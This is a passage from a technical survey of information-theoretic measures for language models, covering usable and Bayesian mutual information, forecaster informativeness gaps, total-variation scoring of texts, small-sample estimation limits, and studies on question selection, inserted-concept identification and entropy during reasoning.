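Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, use the same kind of count for a different purpose. They compress a model's internal states into a limited set of codes and count how often pairs of codes occur together. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, which they chose, so they compare results only within one analysis and don't interpret absolute values. An estimate from a table of answers is likewise limited by the number of answer options. With four options it can't exceed 2 bits,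 however much a text reveals about the subject.

### Information for a limited reader

Shannon's mutual information counts everything an ideal reader could extract. A product of two huge primes determines both of them, so it carries full information about the last digit of the smaller one, but a reader who can't factor the product can't use that information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) discusses two measures for readers with limits.

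The first is usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 as V-information. It starts from a family V of permitted forecasters and compares the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves with and without the signal:

usable information = min over V of loss without X − min over V of loss with X

Recalibrated information fits the definition of usable information. If the permitted forecasters are all the temperature-scaled versions of one model, and constant forecasts when there is no signal, then temperature scaling estimates the usable information.

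The other measure, Bayesian mutual information, takes one reader with particular beliefs and averages over what actually happens:

Bayesian mutual information = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [q(y|x) / q(y)]

Bayesian mutual information is realised information with the reader's own prior, q(y), as the reference. Pimentel and Cotterell contrast it with belief mutual information, which takes the averages under the reader's beliefs and so, like claimed information, uses no outcomes. They describe a reader who thinks a signal is likely to match the quantity being predicted, when the two are in fact unrelated. If there are two equally common values, this reader gives each 50% before seeing the signal and gives the matching value 67% afterwards. Belief mutual information is then 0.082 bits and Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits, while the true mutual information is zero.

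Bayesian mutual information also doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so processing a signal can make it more informative to a limited reader. This probably happened in the maze experiments, where agents solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's whole response, including its reasoning, but did better when they received only corrected probabilities. Yet GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it could see the whole maze.

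Measuring information against a model's own prior can overstate how much the model learns from a text. Suppose the base rate of yes is 90% and the texts are uninformative, but a model gives yes 10% before reading anything and 90% after every text. Its Bayesian mutual information is 2.54 bits, although the target's entropy is only 0.469 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the measure can't exceed the true mutual information if the stated prior is at least as close to the base rate, in KL divergence, as the average posterior is. This model fails that condition. Researchers who report a score against the model's own prior should therefore also report one against the base rate.

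### Comparing miscalibrated forecasters by their use

Bits may be the wrong unit for judging forecasts that guide decisions. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the informativeness gap between two forecasters of a yes/no outcome. The definition assumes a person who takes every forecast at face value and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The gap is the most this person could gain, in any decision problem, by using the first forecaster instead of the second. Payoffs are scaled so that the outcome changes the payoff of any one action by at most 1.

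In the running example, one reader might state 95% for the answer in each 70% note, while another always says 50%. In an even bet on yes or no that wins or loses ½, following the first reader earns 0.2 on average and following the second earns nothing. The second reader does better if a bet on yes wins only slightly more than 0.05 but loses almost 0.95, and a bet on no has the opposite payoffs. When the note's answer is yes, the first reader's 95% is just high enough to justify betting on yes, but that bet loses heavily on average because yes is true only 70% of the time. Following the constant 50% therefore earns 0.25 more on average.

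The gap is therefore 0.2 in one direction and 0.25 in the other, so neither reader is better for every purpose. A calibrated reader who states 70% also has an advantage of 0.2 over the constant forecast, but is never worse than it. Miscalibration is not always this harmful. Feng and colleagues describe a rain forecaster who is certain and correct on 99% of days, and on the rest says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. This forecaster is never worse than a calibrated one who always says 50%.

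Researchers can estimate the gap using only pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Feng and colleagues estimated it for language models that forecast the weather and the price of Bitcoin. The main limitation is that it assumes people take forecasts at face value. Someone who knew that a stated 95% means 70% would do equally well with either of the first two informative readers.

### Total variation and gaming

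KL divergence has no upper limit, so one extreme probability can dominate an average. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, never exceeds 1. The distance between the distribution of actual signal-answer pairs and that of randomly shuffled pairs measures dependence. For the 70% notes, the four possible pairs have frequencies of 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35. Shuffling makes each frequency 0.25, so the distance is 0.2.

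Pinsker's inequality converts the result, a distance of 0.2, into a lower bound on mutual information of 2 × 0.2² / ln 2 ≈ 0.115 bits, close to the true 0.119. The bound is weaker when dependence is strong, since even the maximum distance of 1 gives a lower bound of only 2.9 bits.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses total variation distance to evaluate texts that have no correct answers. A language model judges whether two responses are about the same source, such as two summaries of one article. Let TPR be the share of real pairs it recognises and TNR the share of shuffled pairs it rejects. Then TPR + TNR − 1 is a lower bound on the total variation distance between real and shuffled pairs. The method is meant to discourage gaming, because distorting a response without adding anything from the source can't increase the information it shares with other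 responses.

They tested this on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews, with about 30 writing strategies for each, some faithful and some careless or manipulative. The measure, which used GPT-4o-mini, separated the two groups in all ten sets. When the same model was asked which response was better without seeing the source, it separated them in only four. They then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways that left the content intact. The table shows how well each method distinguished pairs of faithful summaries from pairs that included a problematic one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

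| Alteration | Total variation | Mutual information | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed letter case | 0.707 | 0.618 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Changed format | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Added padding | 0.759 | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Inserted patterns | 0.714 | 0.552 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Total variation started at 0.772 and held up best. But the mutual information estimate came from the token probabilities of a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of divergence. All four alterations also raised the average total variation score, by 0.03 to 0.11, so a higher score doesn't show that a text contains more information. The difference between faithful and problematic writers also shrank more under attack for total variation than for the judges, though it was much larger for total variation to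 begin with. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test writers who deliberately add source details to increase the overlap, which could raise the score without making a text more useful.

### Small samples

Extreme stated probabilities make estimates of realised information unstable. If a model assigns 0.1% to the true answer when the base rate is 50%, that case contributes −8.97 bits. One such case in 200 lowers the average by 0.045 bits, which is more than a third of the information in a note that supports a 70% probability. Overconfidence widens the confidence intervals for the same reason. With 200 of these notes, the 95% interval is about ±0.08 bits for a reader who states 70% and ±0.27 bits for one who states 95%.

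The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a floor for small probabilities. A gentler version mixes each report with a little of the base rate, for example 99% report and 1% base rate. With these weights, no case can score below log₂ 0.01 ≈ −6.64 bits, and mixing lowers no score by more than 0.015 bits. The mixed reports are still probability distributions, so realised information remains a lower bound on the mutual information. The researcher should fix the proportion before looking at the outcomes, because choosing the proportion that gives the best result would bias the estimate.

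Estimates based on counts have the opposite weakness and tend to be too high. Even if reports and answers are unrelated, chance makes some combinations more common than others, and the formula reads this as information. With K different reports, M possible answers and N cases, the average excess is about

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For a table with two reported answers, two true answers and 200 cases, the overestimate is only 0.004 bits. With ten different reports and four true answers, it is 0.097 bits, which is most of the information in a 70% note. Researchers can subtract this amount, or shuffle the outcomes many times to see how much information the formula gives when there is none.

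When a researcher computes I(Q;Y) and the calibration loss from counts, both contain the same excess, which largely cancels in their difference, realised information. The problem is worse for full distributions over several answers because these rarely repeat, and Pohle considers the terms generally problematic to estimate in that case. Recalibrating on one set of cases and scoring on another avoids the problem, because chance patterns in the fitting set don't help on the test set. The resulting estimate is too low on average, although a base rate estimated from few cases can still raise it slightly.

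Intervals also require independent cases. If a model answers each of 50 questions ten times, the sample is closer to 50 cases than to 500. Dey and colleagues found that tests assuming independence can reject calibrated scores, because answers to the same prompt often share mistakes. Resampling whole questions instead of individual answers accounts for the dependence.

The number of samples also limits how large a lower bound on mutual information they can support. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes such a bound from N pairs of signal and target, where the bound is correct with 99% probability whatever the true distribution. They prove that, with at least 96% probability, the bound is no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the limit for 1,000 pairs is about 27 bits.

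The proof relies on rare values. If a distribution has a long tail of values that a sample contains at most once, nobody can tell from the sample whether the tail has millions of values or vastly more. The method has to allow for the smaller number, which limits how much entropy, and therefore how much mutual information, it can prove. Proving 100 bits of mutual information would take about 90 trillion cases.

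The limit rarely matters for the questions in this field, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the target, which is at most 1 bit for a yes/no question and 2 bits for four options. It becomes serious when the target is a long text. Robertson and Koyejo extend the theorem to other divergences and show that total variation is less affected, because the largest value that can be certified from a sample quickly approaches the maximum of 1. This is a reason to prefer total variation for comparing whole documents, but not for multiple-choice questions.

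McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large mutual information as the log loss without the signal minus the log loss with it. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Bayesian mutual information has the same form, which is why a bad prior could inflate it. When there are few possible answers, the base rate gives the entropy without the signal almost exactly, and the difference becomes the lower bound that realised information provides.

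### Without any outcomes

If no true answers are available, a researcher can use a correction from similar questions that have them. This assumes that the model's errors are similar too, which the researcher can't confirm from the new cases. Dey and colleagues prove that, under their probe method, two populations can produce the same answers, confidence scores and probe estimates even though the answers with a given score are right 62% of the time in one and 78% in the other. In that case, no single correction can be accurate for both.

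A more modest option is to show how much the result depends on calibration. For the model with three levels of confidence, claimed information is 0.50 bits using the stated probabilities, 0.25 bits after rescaling them with a temperature of 2, and 0.13 bits with a temperature of 3. If overconfidence of that size is plausible for the model and the kind of question, the whole range is a fairer result than 0.50 bits alone. Coherence tests also work without outcomes, but passing them doesn't narrow the range.

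Robertson and Koyejo's method needs only a record of which responses belong to the same source, so it doesn't require correct answers either. It can show that two summaries share information about an article. But summaries from two models that misread the article in the same way also share information, so agreement between them doesn't establish that either is true.

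## What published uses of these measures show

Researchers have used information measures with language models for several purposes. Woodrow and Piech estimate how much one text tells a reader about another, and Choudhury and colleagues look for the question whose reply should be most informative. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues measure how well a model identifies a concept that they have inserted into its internal state. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues ask when a model that grows more certain of its answer as it reasons also gets closer to the right one.

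| Study | Signal | Target | Reference prior | Posterior | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodrow and Piech | A word, comment or pair of sentences | The response or label people give | The model's stated base rate | Stated probabilities | Log ratio for one pair, checked against human frequencies |
| Choudhury and colleagues | The reply to a question | A hidden entity or a user's taste | Uniform over the model's remaining guesses | Computed from token probabilities for replies | Claimed |
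| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The altered internal state | The inserted concept | Uniform, by design | Token probabilities at an intermediate layer | Table-based |
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | A step of reasoning | The answer | The model's answers before the step | The model's answers after the step | Claimed (fall in entropy) and realised (gain for the right answer) |

The most direct test of the original argument would be to average the divergence of stated posteriors from a prior and compare the result with a known mutual information. None of the four studies does this, but each tests something close to it.

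### Scoring pairs of texts

Woodrow and Piech use three sets of human data. In Words, a word-association dataset, people gave 10,469 different responses to the cue words. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In GoEmotions, three to five raters chose from 28 emotions to describe a Reddit comment. The response frequencies give p(y|x) and p(y), and therefore the correct log ratio for each pair.

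Their method, PromptNCE, takes its form from a guessing game. Suppose a list contains the response that someone really gave to a cue, mixed with others drawn at random according to their base rates. An ideal guesser would give each candidate the probability

P(yᵢ is the real response) = [p(yᵢ|x) / p(yᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(yⱼ|x) / p(yⱼ)]

The numerator is the ratio whose logarithm they want to estimate, but the denominator depends on the rest of the list. If three candidates have ratios of 8, 1 and 1, the first gets 80%. If a candidate with a ratio of 11 replaces one of the others, the first gets 40%. The logarithm of its percentage falls by one bit, although the cue and the response haven't changed.

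The prompt therefore asks instead how likely a person is to give each response on the list. The "other" option described earlier lets the model's figure approximate p(y|x). A separate prompt asks for the base rate, and the estimate is the logarithm of the first figure minus the logarithm of the base rate. The models seem to answer the question in the prompt instead of playing the guessing game. With a closed list and no base rate, the estimates for Words had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the correct log ratios, and subtracting the logarithm of the base rate raised it to 0.71. If the models had been ideal guessers, their probabilities would already have had the base rate divided out, and this subtraction would have counted it twice.

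The table shows rank correlations with the human values for Claude Sonnet 4, which did better than GPT-5.2 overall. Each dataset contributed 500 pairs, and each list had five candidates, except for ChaosNLI, where each had three.

| Method | Words | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimating p(y\|x)** | | | |
| Direct question | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Closed list | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
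| List with "other" | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| **Estimating the log ratio** | | | |
| Direct questions | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Closed list | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| List with "other" | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| List with "other", true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | about the same |
| True base rates alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

The "other" option helps most with Words, where the five candidates are a tiny fraction of the possible responses. It makes no difference in ChaosNLI, where the list already contains all three labels. Its advantage mostly disappears once the estimate includes a base rate. In Words and GoEmotions, the log ratios vary mainly because the base rates do, so better conditional probabilities barely change the ranking. Even when the estimate uses the true base rates, direct questions do just as well, at 0.89 and 0.66.

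In the last row, ranking the word pairs by the true base rates, without using the cue or a model, gives a correlation of 0.86. In GoEmotions, the true base rates alone do better (0.77) than combining them with Claude's conditional probabilities (0.65). A high correlation on these two datasets may therefore mostly reflect which responses are rare. ChaosNLI is a better test of whether the model's probabilities capture how responses depend on the signal, because base rates are useless there. The correlation of 0.78 on ChaosNLI is evidence that they do.

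A perfect rank correlation wouldn't show that the number of bits is right, because a model that overstated every base rate tenfold would lower every log ratio by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits without changing the ranking. In a published test on GoEmotions with 25 candidates, Claude's conditional probabilities were ranked about equally well with the closed list and the list with "other" (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). But the slope relating estimated to true probabilities, which should be 1, was 0.73 for the closed list and 1.63 for the list with "other".

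The researchers' choices also partly determine the scale. The base-rate prompt for Words gives the model a range of 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the base rate of most words. When a model reports a probability of zero, Woodrow and Piech replace it with one in a million. For a response with a base rate of 0.05%, this gives a log ratio of about −9 bits, whereas a floor of one in a hundred thousand would give about −5.6 bits.

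The paper's recalibration test is hard to reconcile with its view that the errors lie in the models' knowledge and not in calibration. With lists of 25 candidates, isotonic regression fitted on 200 other pairs raised the correlation for GoEmotions from 0.47 to 0.67. Isotonic regression preserves the order of the conditional probabilities and the order of the base rates, but it can change the order of their log ratios. The improvement therefore implies that miscalibration had damaged the ranking as well as the scale. The models' knowledge also matters. When GPT-5.2 estimated the same 50 conditional probabilities ten times, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only 0.43 with the human data. Averaging the ten runs raised the correlation with the human data to 0.44.

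ChaosNLI would be a good dataset for testing the original argument. It has three labels and 100 votes for each pair of sentences, so a researcher could elicit the whole distribution, average its divergence from the base rate, and compare the result with the mutual information in the votes. GoEmotions is less suitable because each comment has only three to five raters, so a single vote changes a label's frequency by 20 to 33 percentage points.

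Woodrow and Piech also apply the method where no correct values exist. A teacher wrote summaries of what 100 programming students understood, and the method scored how well each summary identified the student's code among other students' attempts. The teacher's summary scored higher than a generic one in 88% of comparisons using code the teacher had seen, and in 73.5% using code the student wrote later. Under an alternative measure, based on token probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the teacher's summary scored higher in only 27% and 18% of cases, well below the 50% expected by chance. Woodrow and Piech fairly describe this as a proof of concept, since the comparison requires only knowing which summary scores higher, and even that depended on the method.

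### Choosing the next question

In 20 Questions, the hidden entity is the target, Y, and the reply to a question is the signal, X. To choose a question by the information it should provide, *BED-LLM* needs a joint distribution of entity and reply before anyone has replied. There are two ways to build one from a language model:

r₁(x,y) = q(y) q(x|y)

r₂(x,y) = q(x) q(y|x)

For r₁, the model names possible entities and then predicts the reply for each. For r₂, it predicts the reply and then names entities that would fit it. Choudhury and colleagues call these the prior–likelihood and data–estimation pairings. With true probabilities, the two products are equal by Bayes' rule. But a language model produces each factor in answer to a different prompt, so its two products may not be equal.

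Suppose the entity is either a dog or a fish, and the question is whether it lives in water. If a model starts with the entity, it might give each animal a probability of 50%, then give "yes" a probability of 95% for the fish and 5% for the dog. Under r₁, the reply then carries 1 − h(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits of information about the entity. If the same model starts with the reply, it might give "yes" a probability of 30%, then give the fish 80% after "yes" and 40% after "no". Under r₂, the reply carries about 0.10 bits. Both figures are correct mutual informations, but they are computed from different joint distributions.

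Choudhury and colleagues prefer r₁ when the target is more complicated than the reply. Calculating information from r₁ requires the entropy of a reply with a few possible values, while r₂ requires the entropy over every entity the model could name. They argue that models are better at producing sensible examples from such a large space than at distributing probability over it.

Before each question, the model lists possible entities. The program removes those that conflict with earlier replies and gives the rest equal probability. This is a deliberate departure from the model's own prior, which Choudhury and colleagues found heavily concentrated on a few entities. The model then proposes questions, and the program reads the token probabilities of the replies for each entity. With N entities on the list, the expected information from a question is

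H[(1/N) Σₙ q(x|yₙ)] − (1/N) Σₙ H[q(x|yₙ)]

The same subtraction gave 0.80 bits for "Is this person European?" in the earlier example. By Lindley's identity, the result equals the expected divergence of the updated beliefs from the current ones. Bonilla and colleagues also prove this for their questions to experts. But the expectation is over replies that the model predicts, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a real person's replies.

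The tests used 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second copy of the model or a different model gave the replies. The table shows the percentage of games in which GPT-4o had the right answer by the end, with standard errors of up to 5 percentage points.

| How the next question is chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model picks from *BED-LLM*'s candidates | 70 | 50 | 42 |
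| Highest entropy of the reply | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Highest information under r₂ | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| Highest information under r₁, without filtering the entities | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| *BED-LLM* (highest information under r₁, with filtering) | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Across six models and three sets, *BED-LLM*'s success rate averaged about 40 percentage points higher than when the model wrote its own questions. The calculation helps, since a model that judged the same candidates without the calculation did much worse. The choice of joint distribution also matters. For GPT-4o, maximising information under r₂ gave a lower success rate than letting the model write its own questions.

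The program uses the estimates only to pick the question with the highest one, so the number of bits doesn't need to be accurate. Halving every estimate would lead to the same questions. Uneven errors may also do little harm. For example, if two questions would provide 0.70 and 0.75 bits but the estimates are 0.90 and 0.50, the program picks the first question and loses only 0.05 bits, although both estimates are off by at least 0.20. Once the reply arrives, the program works from the reply and no longer needs the estimate.

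Errors do matter if they favour the wrong kind of question. Choosing questions by the entropy of the reply alone leaves out the second term of the formula. A question about thrash metal then looks almost as good as one about Europe, although its reply is uncertain even when the person is known. In the table, this omission lowers GPT-4o's success with celebrities from 86% to 64%.

The drop without filtering is the result most relevant to stated posteriors. In that version, the program accepts the entities the model suggests after reading the conversation, so it relies on the model's own posterior. Choudhury and colleagues report that even GPT-4o often suggested entities that earlier replies had ruled out and became confident too soon, and that this got worse as the conversation got longer. *BED-LLM* works partly because it checks each suggestion against every earlier reply. The six models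 date from 2024, so newer ones may need less checking.

The advantage persisted when the questioner and the answerer were different models, so the questioner's predictions don't have to match the answerer's exactly. In another test, *BED-LLM* asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten. Its recommendations got higher ratings than those of the other methods. But a language model played all 200 users and gave the ratings, so the size of the benefit with people is still unclear.

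### Identifying an inserted concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues set the value of the target themselves, so they know the correct answer in every trial. They use Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. To find a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept such as cats, they compare the model's activity under prompts to talk about cats with its activity under prompts to talk about anything. They add this pattern to the middle layers while the model processes the first exchange of a conversation, then remove it. In a second message, they ask the model which concept, if any, they inserted. The text is fixed in advance and is the same in every trial, so the model can't infer the answer from it. Any success must come from traces in the stored results of the model's earlier processing.

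The nine concepts are cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. The question lists them in shuffled order, each with a number, along with a "no injection" option. The researchers read the probabilities of the numbers from layer 62 using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activity into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They drop the "no injection" option, rescale the other nine probabilities to add up to one, and average over shuffled lists and repeated runs.

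The result is a table with nine rows and nine columns. Write t(j|i) for the average probability of concept j when the researchers inserted concept i, and t̄(j) for its average over all nine rows. Since they insert each concept equally often, the mutual information is

I = (1/9) Σᵢ Σⱼ t(j|i) log₂ [t(j|i) / t̄(j)]

If every row were the same, all the ratios would be 1 and the result would be zero. If each inserted concept always led to one identification that no other concept led to, the result would be log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, the entropy of nine equally likely concepts.

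When the prompt said only that the researchers insert concepts into the model's activity, the table gave 0.61 bits. Adding a document arguing that language models can detect such changes raised this to 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum. The best of 24 combinations of wording and document reached 1.66 bits, but that figure is less representative because the highest of 24 results tends to reflect chance as well as a good prompt.

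At 1.05 bits, the identifications are very uneven across concepts. The model gives the right concept an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% by chance. It identifies programming (99.7%) and truth (95.6%) almost every time, but cats and bread almost never. Programming and truth together receive about three quarters of the probability across all nine rows. The average distribution over identifications has an entropy of about 2.06 bits, so these answers could carry no more than that about the inserted concepts, which is less than the full 3.17 bits.

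Like the earlier table of answers, the calculation doesn't assume that the model is calibrated, and a consistently wrong identification counts as much as a right one. For example, the model gave death an average probability of 10.7% over all rows but only 5.9% when death was the inserted concept. A low probability for death is therefore weak evidence that death was the inserted concept, and the formula counts that evidence as information.

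But the table treats probabilities as if they were the frequencies of sampled answers, so its published figures measure the information in one sampled answer, which can be less than the information in the full distribution. Suppose a model always gave the inserted concept 60% and each of the others 5%. Anyone who saw the whole distribution would know the concept every time, which is 3.17 bits. Someone who saw only one answer drawn from it would get about 1.00 bits, which is the figure the table would show.

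The figures support the conclusion that the effect is specific to each concept. A disturbance that affected the model equally whatever the concept would make all the rows alike and give zero bits. The figures don't show how informative the model's ordinary replies are, because the information drops sharply in the last two layers. In the condition with 0.61 bits, inserting a concept raised the probability that the model would report an insertion only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The figures also leave out "no injection", so they describe the model's choice among concepts when it has to name one, even if it would be more likely to deny that anything had happened.

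Lederman and Mahowald argue that results like these show only that the effects of the inserted pattern persist, not that the model recognises the insertion, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The pattern could make one number on the list more likely without the model detecting that anyone had changed its state. In the 32-billion-parameter model, prompts that improved identification also tended to improve detection (r = 0.68). Two larger models showed no significant correlation, and their best figures for identification were 0.92 and 1.19 bits.

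### Falling entropy during reasoning

When a model reasons step by step, researchers can stop it after each step and estimate the distribution of its final answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cite work that uses the entropy of this distribution to decide when to stop reasoning and which steps to remove, and to predict whether the answer will be right. Several of these studies treat falling entropy as progress toward a solution. But entropy measures only how concentrated the distribution is, so it can also fall as the model settles on a wrong answer.

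A counterexample in the paper shows that the two can come apart completely. A question has two possible answers, and the model gives each 50%. It then writes one of two tokens, c⁺ or c⁻, choosing between them at random with equal probability. After c⁺ it gives the correct answer 90%, and after c⁻ it gives it 10%. Converted into bits, the results are:

| Token | Probability of the correct answer | Fall in entropy | Divergence from 50% | Gain for the correct answer |
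|---|---|---|---|---|
| c⁺ | 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.848 |
| c⁻ | 10% | 0.531 | 0.531 | −2.322 |
| Average | 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 | −0.737 |

Whichever token the model writes, entropy falls by 0.531 bits, from 1 bit to h(0.9) ≈ 0.469. The gain for the correct answer is the log ratio of its probability after the step to its probability before it, which averages ½ log₂(1.8 × 0.2) = ½ log₂ 0.36 ≈ −0.737 bits. In this report's terms, the fall in entropy is the step's claimed information and the average gain is its realised information.

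The numbers are the same as in the horoscope example, but here the model generates the uninformative text itself. Its probabilities are also coherent, since 90% and 10% average to the original 50%. The mutual information between the token and the model's eventual answer is correctly calculated as 0.531 bits. However, the token was chosen at random, so it carries no information about which answer is right. *ML-PWS* (2025), which uses neural networks to estimate the information between time series, notes that its estimates also turn negative when the mismatch between model and data exceeds the true information. Here the true information is zero and the mismatch is 0.737 bits.

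The average gain equals the fall in entropy only if the model is calibrated after the step. If the model moved to 90% for the correct answer with probability s and to 10% otherwise, the average gain would be 0.848s − 2.322(1 − s) bits, which is positive only when s is above about 73%. At s = 90% the model is calibrated, and the gain is 0.531 bits, the same as the fall in entropy. Between 73% and 90%, the gain is positive but smaller than the fall in entropy.

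Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues state the missing condition as the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption. Under this assumption, the average gain for the correct answer is positive among steps that lower the entropy. They prove that if reasoning in the training data is informative about the answer that follows, a model that matches the data closely enough will have the same property. But the proof concerns the model's own answer, which may be wrong. They expect the assumption to hold more often after training on correct solutions, although they don't derive it from any training method.

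Testing the assumption at every step would take too much computation, so they used a simpler measure on 16 open models. At intervals in each piece of reasoning, they sampled 16 continuations and estimated the entropy of the answers and the surprise of the correct answer. A positive correlation between the two means the correct answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain. The table gives the average correlation for some models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on algebra problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

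| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled 7B | Reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

For the base versions of Llama and Gemma, the correct answer tended to become less probable as certainty grew. The tuned versions showed the opposite pattern. Qwen's base model already had a strong positive correlation on the school problems, so tuning can't be the only cause. But tuning does seem to contribute, because a small Gemma base model's correlation rose from negative to positive when Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues trained it on worked solutions to school problems. The content of the reasoning matters too,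 since shuffling its tokens lowered a small tuned Qwen model's correlation from 0.74 to about zero.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that post-training often harms calibration, because the correlation measures only whether changes within one piece of reasoning go in the same direction. A model could move toward the correct answer at most steps and end up far too confident. The correlation also ignores scale, so it would be high even if entropy fell by one bit each time the surprise of the correct answer fell by a hundredth of a bit. A high correlation supports using entropy to decide when to stop reasoning, but it doesn't show how many bits of information about the correct answer a fall in entropy represents.

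Part of the DeepSeek model's −0.77 on MATH may come from replies that the model never finished. The experiments limited reasoning to 600 tokens and counted every unreadable reply as the same "null" answer. If most of the model's continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, they would all count as the same answer, so the entropy would be low and the correct answer would look improbable. The paper's explanation for weak results on this set is that models become confidently wrong on problems beyond their ability, which may also be true here.
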